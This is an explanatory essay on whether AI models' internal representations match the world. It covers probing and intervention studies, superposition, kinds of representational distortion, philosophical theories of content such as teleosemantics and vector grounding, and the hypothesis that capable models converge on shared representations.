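# Whether AI models represent the world accurately, and how their representations can be distorted

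## Learned models, internal representations and the ways they can be wrong

Most current artificial intelligence systems use neural networks, programs that learn from examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer. As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, some of which correspond to things outside the program, such as the squares of a game board, the latitude of a city, or the mood of a reviewer. Engineers and philosophers call these internal representations. A network can answer well with inaccurate representations or badly with accurate ones, so a user who sees only the answers cannot easily tell how accurate the representations are.

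### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights determine what the network does. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output on an example with the output the developers want, expresses the mismatch as a single number called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Repeating this millions or billions of times produces a network that does the task well, through intermediate steps that nobody chose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, early layers in an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or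 objects.

A language model is a neural network trained on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in text containing trillions of words. The pretrained model can continue any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, called post-training, developers train the model on examples of good responses. People also rank alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and computer code, where a program can check the result, developers can reward correct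 answers directly.

All of these stages score only the model's outputs, so its internal states change only in so far as the change improves those outputs. But the fact that a model's training began with predicting words doesn't mean that predicting words is all it does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy, which confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does.

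### States, directions and superposition

An internal state is the pattern of numbers, called activations, inside a network while it processes an input. Activations differ from one input to the next, even though the network's weights stay fixed after training. Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, has 34 layers, and each layer outputs a list of 2,560 numbers for every token of the input.

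Such a list defines a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network stores a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in that space. The further the state lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. To read the feature off, one multiplies the state and the direction number by number and adds up the products (the dot product). That large models store features this way is still a hypothesis, but a good deal of evidence supports it.

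If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, 2,560 dimensions could hold at most 2,560 features. In superposition, a model stores more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in two dimensions. Three features, say "is in French", "mentions a dog" and "is about music", are drawn as arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the other two. The dot product of any two arrows is −½.

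Suppose a text is in French and has neither of the other properties. The state is then the French arrow, and the readings are 1 for French and −½ for each of the others. Networks commonly include a step that turns negative numbers into zero. This step removes both false readings, so two dimensions represent three features without error here. If the French text also mentions a dog, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both features appear at half strength. If all three properties are present, the arrows cancel and the state is zero. A text with none of the properties also has a state of zero, so later layers cannot distinguish the two texts.

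When a network stores features in overlapping directions, how much they interfere with each other depends on how often they occur together. If three features each appear independently in one text in a hundred, all three appear together in one text in a million. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were common, but stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon, when they were rare. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, overlapping features count as superposition only if a single decoding procedure can recover each one to within a stated tolerance.

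### Probes and interventions

To find out what a state contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, saved the internal state at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from those states. On places they had held back, the formula for the largest model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates. For places within New York City, the figure was 36 percent. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) applied nonlinear probes to descriptions of places and found location most precisely encoded in the later layers.

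A good probe score shows only that the information is present. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports scores of 50 to 59 percent on the same worldwide set of places using static word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other in text.

An intervention goes further than observing a model's internal states, because the researcher changes one and watches the output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a case in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one unit whose value tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote positive text when they fixed that unit at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero.

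Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a later example from the company's own model, Claude. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude outputs "Austin". When researchers replaced its intermediate representation of Texas with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, made the same swap in Gemma-3-4B. They measured how far the state at the word "Dallas" lay along a direction for "Texas", subtracted that amount, and added four times as much along a direction for "California". Across their questions about states and countries, swaps at the city's name could redirect the answer 92 to 98 percent of the time. A probe could also read the state or country at the position where the answer appears, but the model did not use the information there.

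### Three things called accuracy

From here on, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses as standing for it, and that can be wrong about it. Carrying information about something is not enough to make a state capable of being wrong about it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person in prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, but they are wrong about it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.

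A hypothetical model makes the different kinds of accuracy easier to distinguish. Four towns, Alton, Burley, Corfe and Denby, lie on a straight road running east, at 0, 10, 30 and 40 kilometres from Alton. Developers train a network only to answer which of two towns lies further east. Each town has a position along a direction inside the network, and the later layers compare these positions.

Output accuracy is the share of questions the network gets right. Accuracy of a single state means that the state puts its town in the right place. For example, the state for Burley should put it at 10. Structural accuracy, or fidelity, means that the order and distances among all the states match those among the towns.

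Suppose the internal positions are 0, 20, 25 and 40. The order is correct, so every answer is correct and training makes no further corrections. But the map puts Burley 5 kilometres from Corfe and 20 from Alton, when it is really 20 from Corfe and 10 from Alton. The error would show up only if somebody used the same map for a new question, such as which neighbour is nearer to Burley.

The reverse can also happen, where the output is wrong even though the map is right. Suppose the people who ranked answers in post-training wrongly believed that Corfe was the last town on the road. Their rankings could change the later layers so that the network names Corfe instead of Denby, while the positions stay at their correct values of 30 and 40.

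A network can also get every individual state wrong and still get the structure right. If it places the towns at 100, 110, 130 and 140, each town is off by 100 kilometres but every distance between them is correct. This is an error only if the network uses the starting point for something. Gurnee and Tegmark found something similar when they left an entire country out of the data for fitting their probe. The probe tended to place the country correctly relative to the others but not in its absolute position. They suspected that the probe had memorised the conversion from the model's coordinates to latitude and longitude, in which case the error was in the probe.

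A program can also produce perfect outputs without a model of the world. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. They say a system has a world model only if some simple function maps its internal state to a simplified version of the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by its position on a floor plan. They call the model causal only if it also helps determine what the system does.

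### Five kinds of distortion

A floor plan leaves out nearly everything in a room and may still be all the robot needs. Anyone judging the harm done by a mismatch between a representation and its domain must therefore first describe what kind of mismatch it is. The four towns provide one example of each kind.

| Distortion | What the network holds | A question it still gets right | A question it gets wrong |
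|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No Corfe; the road runs from Burley straight to Denby | How far is Denby from Alton? | Which town comes after Burley, going east? |
| Merging | Corfe and Denby as one town at 35 km | Is Corfe east of Burley? | How far is Corfe from Denby? |
| Displacement | Positions of 0, 20, 25 and 40 km | Is Corfe east of Burley? | Which neighbour is nearer to Burley? |
| Invention | A second road from Alton to Denby, which nobody built | How far is Burley from Alton? | Can one drive from Alton to Denby without passing through Burley? |
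| Fragmentation | Burley stored once under its name and again, unconnected, as "the market town" | How far is Burley from Alton? | Burley's bridge has closed; is the market town's bridge open? |

Several of these have counterparts in trained networks or in the geometry of superposition. The three features that Elhage and colleagues' network dropped are omissions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate condition, partial representation, in which a network drops some features entirely and the rest overlap. The three arrows that cancel to zero are an example of merging, because two quite different inputs produce the same state.

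In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours when neither is present in the input. A later step can filter out these small readings, but some precision is lost. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats such interference as distortion traded for greater capacity.

Fragmentation is harder to see from outside, because each piece may be accurate. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for it by testing whether Llama-2 represented latitude one way for cities and in an unrelated way for natural landmarks. They fitted probes on data that left out one type of place, then tested them on that type. For the largest model and the worldwide data, the average error rose from 0.113 to 0.147, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, which is evidence that the model uses largely the same map for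 different types of place. The low score for New York is more ambiguous. The model may represent those places in the wrong positions, which would be displacement, or it may not represent the positions of many of them at all.

Five views of learned models differ on how common such distortions are and how much they matter. The first is that a language model's states can be about the towns themselves, and not only about what people have written about towns. The second is that capable models converge on the structure of the world, whatever their design. A third, opposing view is that models hold useful fragments that never add up to a coherent picture. The fourth is that any useful model has to simplify and distort, and the fifth is that models inherit the categories and records of the people who make them. Much of the disagreement is about evidence: how to show that an internal state is wrong,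 whether wrong answers show that the internal representation is wrong, whether success at a task requires an accurate representation, and what information compression loses. When the model describes people, another question is who may correct it.

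## Whether language models represent the world or only what people write about it

Language models learn about towns, people and dates mostly from text. If a model's internal state puts a town in the wrong country, the state could be about the town and wrong, or it could be about what people write and correctly record a mistake that most of them make. Deciding between these descriptions requires a theory of what a state is about. Philosophers developed several such theories for animals and people long before language models existed, and much of their work went into explaining how a state could be wrong at all.

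### How a state can be wrong

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever causes it. A frog has nerve cells that fire when a fly crosses its view, and the frog then strikes with its tongue. A bee or an airgun pellet makes the same cells fire. Under this theory, the firing is therefore about flies, bees or pellets, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. Any other apparent error would likewise add its cause to the list of things the state is about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for a list joined by "or".

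Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea answered the problem with versions of teleosemantics, which holds that a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking. The state gets this function from a history of selection or learning. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but their function is to pump, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping having kept earlier animals alive. The frog's cells exist because similar cells led its ancestors to food. When they fire in response to a pellet, they fail at that function, so their firing misrepresents the pellet.

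This history leaves some doubt about what the cells' function is to track. In the frog's past, flies, food and small dark moving things nearly always occurred together. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that Shea picks out flies or food, because only these explain why frogs kept the habit of snapping. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) instead describes a toad's states as representing "small, dark, moving objects", and on that description a toad that snaps at a moving pellet is not wrong. For a language model, what is true, what people believe and what people write usually coincide. Much of the dispute over whether models represent the world or only text is about which of the three training selects for.

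Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact copy of a living person. This Swampman would talk and act like the original, but teleosemantics has the odd consequence that its states are about nothing, because no selection or training shaped them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe a Swamp LLM, an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained language model. They accept that its states would also be about nothing, because nothing in the network's past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Following Shea, they add that learning from feedback can create functions just as evolution can, so even a short period of training would begin to make the network's states about something.

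Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects with a less far-fetched case. Suppose developers give one of two identical copies of a model further training with human feedback, but no weights change because the model was already as good as it could get. If this training is what connects states to the world, then only the trained copy's states refer to things in the world, even though the copies are still identical. Companies constantly copy and back up their models, so Søgaard thinks the theory leads to absurd results. This may be less strange than it looks, since a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. But if the theory is right, working out what a network's states are about would require a record of its training as well as its weights.

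### The case that models represent only text

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the sceptical view its best-known illustration in 2020. As Williams retells it, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one speaker in the other's place. Its replies seem sensible, but when the speaker mentions coconuts, the octopus cannot connect the signal with them because it has no experience of coconuts. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text likewise has the form of language without the meaning.

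*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a conclusion similar to that of the octopus example, but argues from teleosemantics rather than intuition. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. If most texts make the same false statement, a model that predicts the falsehood gets a lower loss than one that predicts the truth. The paper concludes that the states of a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics (how often words appear near one another). Fine-tuning, or post-training, then redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of the model's outputs. On this view, the states never represent the world itself, although the paper also argues that a system can understand things without states that do.

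Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, instead treats a language model as a model in the sense that a city map is one, and argues that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents. Resemblance alone cannot determine this, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. The user's intention cannot determine it either. If it did, a map of Lisbon would become a very inaccurate map of Brussels when someone tried to find their way around Brussels with it, but that person is misusing a map of Lisbon.

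Applied to language models, this means that they represent a class of appropriate texts constructed by their makers, rather than the world or language in general. The makers remove duplicate paragraphs, texts with blacklisted words, and texts that a program rates as low quality because they differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They then fine-tune the model towards the style and behaviour they want. In Ruyant's view, the model's answers are mostly fictitious examples of such texts, and a person who talks to a chatbot is taking part in a fiction. Because this claim is about the model as a whole, it leaves room for individual internal states that are about real towns, just as a novel can include an accurate street map.

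### The case that models represent the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how lists of numbers inside a network could in themselves be about anything outside language, whether or not a person interprets them. They call this the vector grounding problem. They argue that such a list is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

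They see no great obstacle to meeting the first condition. People who perceive and act in the world wrote the training texts, so the texts carry information about it. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others say or write, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. Unlike people, a language model depends on such testimony for everything.

For the second condition, they point to fine-tuning. In their simplified example, the people who compare answers always prefer the more truthful one. Training then strengthens internal states that carry correct information about the world, because they help produce truthful answers. These states only need to have the function of being accurate, and they can fail at it, so the model can still be wrong about many things. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that truth becomes a standard for a model's internal states only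 through this kind of fine-tuning.

Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model's words mean anything, when pretraining gives the model most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's abilities are a separate matter from whether its states are about anything, since quite simple animals have states that are about things and an impressive system could have none.

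Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough for a model to represent the world. People can describe one fact in a vast number of ways. A network that stores the fact and works out the wordings from it needs far less capacity than one that memorises every wording, so training to predict text can favour internal states that track facts. The best evidence comes from networks trained on board games such as Othello, where fixed rules generate all the data. For ordinary text, they expect this to happen only in limited domains.

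*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023; published in 2026 in an issue dated 2023) makes the most direct attack on the fine-tuning argument. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, so the world its states represent also selects those states. In fine-tuning, a person compares the model's answer with their own beliefs and rates it, and the model receives only the rating. Cojocariu concludes that the model's link to the world depends on the rater's. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars, where "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum. The model keeps recommending that they go outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

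The Mars example is a weaker objection than it seems, because people's beliefs also go out of date. Someone who returns from a year at a remote research station has outdated beliefs, but they are still beliefs about the world. The point about raters is harder to answer. If the raters share a false belief, training rewards the falsehood, but wherever they are right, selection for truth looks the same as selection for agreement with them. The same problem arises in deciding whether the frog represents flies or small dark things.

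The objection also applies more to some kinds of training than to others. When a program runs a piece of code and checks the result, the reward does not depend on what any rater believes about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later post on the Brains Blog, point to robot models trained on a combination of images, bodily states and actions, so at least some internal states survive training because they help bring about an outcome in the world. Raters checking the location of a town, by contrast, usually have to rely on memory or on more text.

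### When a match between structures counts

Williams tries to link a system's internal states to the world through structural correspondence, where relations among the states match relations among things outside. Such matches are too common for a match alone to make the states about those things. Distances among states in a frog's brain could happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's states are not about asteroids. Williams therefore also requires the system to exploit the match. Its processing must respond to the internal relations, and its success at some task must depend on how well those relations match the ones outside.

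Some evidence suggests that language models represent the world, not only what people write about it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a list of numbers to the internal state, which moves it from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list while the model processed "China" gave "Beijing", and for "Somalia" it gave "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

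The second requirement depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and people go on writing "Warsaw". "Warsaw" would still be a success for a model whose only task is to continue text in a likely way, but a failure for one trained with feedback to give true answers.

But knowing a model's task does not settle whether the model relies on its internal states matching the facts or matching word patterns. A purely pretrained model might use an accurate table of capitals to predict text, and even depart from it to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. Williams suggests testing this with cases where facts and word patterns differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", its actual capital. Researchers could shift the model's internal states towards the true pairs or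 towards the common ones, and see which change helps the model more at its task.

Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They used a probe to estimate where the internal state for a city should be, given the city's real coordinates, and pushed the state further away from that point. The two models they tested became significantly worse at naming the city's country, so the models used something related to location. But Chen and colleagues did not make the comparison with word patterns. Also, neither model had received feedback training, so by Williams's standard they should have measured whether the models produced likely text, not whether the answers were true.

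### Maps and timelines from word patterns

If word patterns alone can produce a map, finding one inside a model doesn't show that the model's states are about places. Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 probe for coordinates began much of this debate. Two papers from 2026 have since examined how much of such a map simple word patterns can produce.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why such maps arise. For any two words, let P(a, b) be the probability that they appear near each other, and P(a) and P(b) the probabilities of each word alone. Their association score is roughly

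log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ],

which is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would produce. Simple word-vector models give each word a list of numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two lists comes close to the score of the two words.

Now suppose the score depends only on how far apart two things are in time. In a made-up example, each season scores 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. Two numbers per season are enough to reproduce every score: spring is (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0) and winter (0, −1). These four points lie on a circle in calendar order, although nobody specified that the seasons form a cycle.

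Karkada and colleagues prove the general result. When the score depends only on distance, the word vectors consist of waves of increasing frequency. Months form a loop and historical years form an open curve, both with small ripples, and a linear formula can recover coordinates in time or space. For a cycle in which association fades exponentially with distance, the size of the nth wave is proportional to

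√[ 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) ],

where σ measures how slowly association fades, in units of half a cycle. If σ is 1, which for months means a fading distance of half a year, the second wave is about half the size of the first and the third about a third. The vectors therefore record rough position strongly and exact position weakly. The predicted shapes closely match those that Karkada and colleagues found in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

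They also deleted every sentence in which two months appear together, and the circle remained. The time of year affects how people use many other words, such as "snow", and these words are enough to put the months in order. So the pattern in the text comes from the seasons, which exist outside the text.

Barenholtz measured how much of the published maps such patterns can account for. He first used fixed word vectors, which recovered about half the variation in coordinates but cannot distinguish places that share a name. For a fairer comparison, he used vectors that give each Wikipedia article its own fixed representation, learned from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. He compared these vectors with the smallest Llama-2 model, using only places that had a vector.

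| | Fixed article vectors | Llama-2, smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in latitude accounted for | 79% | 89% |
| Variation in longitude accounted for | 79% | 90% |
| Median error in location | 2,448 km | 758 km |
| Variation in year of death accounted for (historical figures) | 80% | 82% |

Each article vector is tied to a particular place or person, while Llama-2 is given a name and has to identify which one is meant. Even so, Llama-2 locates places much more precisely, though most of its improvement over simple word vectors comes from getting the country right. Barenholtz replaced each of its predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, which corrected the country but discarded all the model's information about positions within countries. The variation accounted for still rose from 88 percent to 93 percent for latitude and 94 percent for longitude. The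 correlation between predicted and true latitude within countries was only 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model could hardly put historical figures from the same century in order.

In another test, Barenholtz removed the part of Llama-2's internal states that a linear formula could predict from the fixed word vectors. The probe then accounted for only 27 to 39 percent of the variation in coordinates, down from 88 percent. Much of the information the probe had used was therefore also present in word associations. For example, the vectors for names of places further east tend to be closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for names of places further west tend to be closer to those for American universities.

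The maps can be accurate even if they come from word patterns. A surveyor could draw a decent map of the towns in a region from travel times alone. Its errors would be predictable, such as placing two towns too far apart because the road between them crosses a mountain. A map from word patterns should likewise go wrong where writing departs from geography. British spelling is a useful clue to longitude on average, but it is misleading for Jamaica. The coarseness of the maps is a better argument against their accuracy, at least in the models Barenholtz tested, which date from 2023 and are small by current standards. The co-occurrence explanation mainly weakens the inference that a model has an internal state about places because a probe succeeds. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

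### One false state under each account

Suppose a border runs between Corfe and Denby, two of the four towns on the road. Denby is in the eastern country, but most texts put it in the western one. A chatbot's internal state also represents Denby as being in the western country, and the chatbot answers accordingly.

| Account | What the state is about | Is the state wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Whatever produces it, including false texts | No, and it never could be |
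| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after pretraining only | Which words appear near "Denby" | No, it matches the texts |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after fine-tuning | What people believe about Denby | No, if people share the mistake |
| Ruyant | The whole model represents text that its makers count as appropriate | The answer is a failure if their standard rules out false geography; the internal state is a separate question |
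| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Denby, if training selected such states for accuracy | Yes |
| Williams | Denby or word patterns, depending on which match explains the model's success | Yes if it is Denby, no if it is word patterns |
| Cojocariu | Patterns in text about Denby | Not about Denby; the mistake belongs to the writers |

An atlas shows that the state does not match the border, whichever account is right, but the accounts differ on what would count as a repair. Suppose an engineer changes the state so that it places Denby in the eastern country. This corrects an error if the state is about Denby, but introduces one if the state is about what people write. In the second case, the model should become worse at predicting how a typical text about Denby continues.

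The state might also represent something that people have no ready word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière now take seriously the idea that models, because their training is so different from human learning, have contents that do not match human concepts. For example, a state that seems to represent a town's country might track which country's newspapers mention the town most. In that case the state could be right about Denby, and the error would come from later layers that use it as if it showed which country Denby is in.

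If a chatbot's developers rewarded factual accuracy, there is a good case that the state is about Denby and is wrong. It doesn't matter much that no rater ever asked about Denby. A frog's cells can be wrong about a pellet that no frog has met before, because the function belongs to the mechanism rather than to each firing. But this argument works only if the model locates places, including Denby, with a general mechanism that training has shaped for accuracy. If the model relies on a separate word association for each town, raters' corrections about other towns don't give the state for Denby that function.

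## The view that capable models converge on the structure of the world

If separately built models arrange towns, animals or colours in the same way, one explanation is that the arrangement exists in the world and each model has learned it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when the networks differ in design, training task and kind of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows because both are produced by the same underlying world.

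If this view is right, pictures that lie close together in one network's representations should have descriptions that lie similarly close together in another's. The individual numbers need not correspond, and the first network may use 768 of them for each picture while the second uses 4,096 for each sentence.

### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is that every task a network performs rules out some representations. In the example of the four towns, a distorted map was enough to tell which town lies further east, but a network that must estimate every distance needs a map that differs from the correct one by little more than a shift, flip or stretch. Predicting all kinds of text or images amounts to a huge number of tasks, so few representations should work for all of them.

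The second reason is capacity. Two small networks may both be unable to express the best representation and so learn different approximations of it, while larger networks are more likely to reach it. This argument holds only if a single best representation exists. The third reason is that training favours simple solutions, which matters because a large network could also fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias towards simplicity grows with network size.

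### What an ideal learner converges to

Huh and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for an idealised world that consists of a sequence of separate events. A camera records each event as a photograph, and a writer records it as a sentence.

A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether the two come from nearby moments or from moments picked independently. It gives each observation a list of numbers, and its verdict on a pair is the dot product of the two lists. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities of each alone, and let p be the share of training pairs that really are nearby. The best possible verdict is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is nearby:

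log [ p × P(a, b) / ((1 − p) × P(a) × P(b)) ]

This splits into two parts:

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + log [ p / (1 − p) ]

The first part, usually called pointwise mutual information, is the association score from which Karkada and colleagues derived their maps and calendars. The second part is the same for every pair. An ideal learner therefore makes the similarity of any two observations equal to their pointwise mutual information plus a constant.

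For example, suppose that dark clouds and rain each make up 10 percent of observations, and that 4 percent of nearby pairs consist of dark clouds followed by rain. Picking observations independently would produce that pair 1 percent of the time, so the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.39. If half the training pairs are nearby, the constant is zero and the dot product should be 1.39. A second learner is trained on sentences about the same events, in which dark clouds and rain appear at the same rates, so it also arrives at 1.39. The two learners' similarities match for every pair, though they may represent the observations with different lists of numbers.

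The last step works only if each observation identifies its event exactly. Tea with sugar looks the same as tea without in a photograph, so a learner trained on photographs would merge two events that a learner trained on sentences could keep apart. Huh and colleagues write that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in such cases two models can agree only as far as their inputs share information. In a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise detailed descriptions of images at several lengths. The longer the caption, the better its representation agreed with a vision model's representation of the image.

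The proof also assumes ample data, successful training and a world smooth enough for dot products to reproduce all the scores. It assumes that the camera and the writer record the same events equally often, although people photograph weddings far more often than tax returns. It covers a family of contrastive learners, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next token.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models agree across different kinds of data but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The derivation partly answers this objection by supplying a target, the table of scores for all pairs. But this table can miss a lot. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when one of its two switches is up and the other is down, and each switch is up half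 the time, independently of the other. Whichever way one switch is set, the lamp is on half the time. Every pairwise score is therefore zero, so the table doesn't show that the switches control the lamp.

### Natural abstractions

The researcher John Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that observations lose no information. He starts from the idea that little of the information about a system matters elsewhere. To predict what a gas will do to the rest of an engine, one usually needs its temperature, pressure and volume, not the position of every molecule. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, most physical systems can be summarized this briefly, the summaries are the concepts people typically use, and a wide variety of minds and machines would learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth adds in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that something like this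 must often be true for science to work as it does.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a model can leave out the molecules without misrepresenting anything that matters at a distance. The argument is weaker in moving from useful concepts to unique ones. A reader's comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes usefulness from uniqueness and cites competing schools within a science as evidence against a single natural theory of each phenomenon. Towns, for instance, can be grouped by region, size or the road they lie on, and each grouping is useful for something. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme, formalises proofs of several of the programme's theoretical results but criticises the programme's progress and methods.

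### How researchers measure agreement

To compare two models, researchers give them the same items, or matched items such as photographs and their captions, and record each model's internal states. For example, a vision model and two language models might each place five items along a line.

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Language model A | 10 | 9 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
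| Language model B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 |

One measure is the fraction of items that have the same nearest neighbour in both models. In the vision model, the cat and the dog are nearest to each other, as are the car and the lorry, and the horse is nearest to the dog. All five items have the same nearest neighbour in Model A, so its score is 1. In Model B, the dog's nearest neighbour is the horse instead of the cat, so its score is 0.8. A model that placed the items at random would score 0.25 on average, because each item has four possible neighbours.

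The other common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the distances between all the items. It first subtracts each model's average position from the position of each item, which for the vision model leaves −5, −4, −2, 5 and 6. It then multiplies the values for every pair of items to get a table of similarities, called a kernel. Car and lorry get 5 × 6 = 30, and cat and car get −25. CKA multiplies the two models' tables entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by a factor for the size of each table's values, so that identical tables score 1. With one number per item, CKA equals the square of the ordinary correlation. For the vision model and model A, it is 85² / (106 × 162), or 0.42, because model A puts the horse far from the other animals. For the vision model and model B, it is 0.99. Model B is therefore closer to the vision model by CKA, while model A is closer by the previous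 measure.

Huh and colleagues used shared neighbours for their main tests, after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, counting ten neighbours for each image and caption. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, which is fewer than two shared neighbours in every ten. The agreement is still real, since chance for any one pair of layers is about 0.01.

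### The 2026 tests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can seem more alike than they are. CKA gives even unrelated states a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 have 768 pairs.

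To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer belonged to their images, and recalculated the best match each time. They set a threshold t that a score would exceed by chance only 5 percent of the time. An observed score s at or below t becomes 0, and a higher one becomes (s − t) / (1 − t), so perfect agreement still scores 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images as before. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on distances, even among close neighbours. The group therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that models converge only on which items are near which.

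*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests why models might agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Models might all record the same attributes for a cat, such as having fur and living indoors, but weight them differently. Items that share many attributes would then be close together in every model, while the exact distances would vary. When the researchers broke the models' representations down into a small number of attribute-like features, agreement between models typically rose. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The pattern suggested that noise in a representation shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency. A word a hundred times rarer would then have about ten times as much noise, and models would agree least about things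 people seldom write about.

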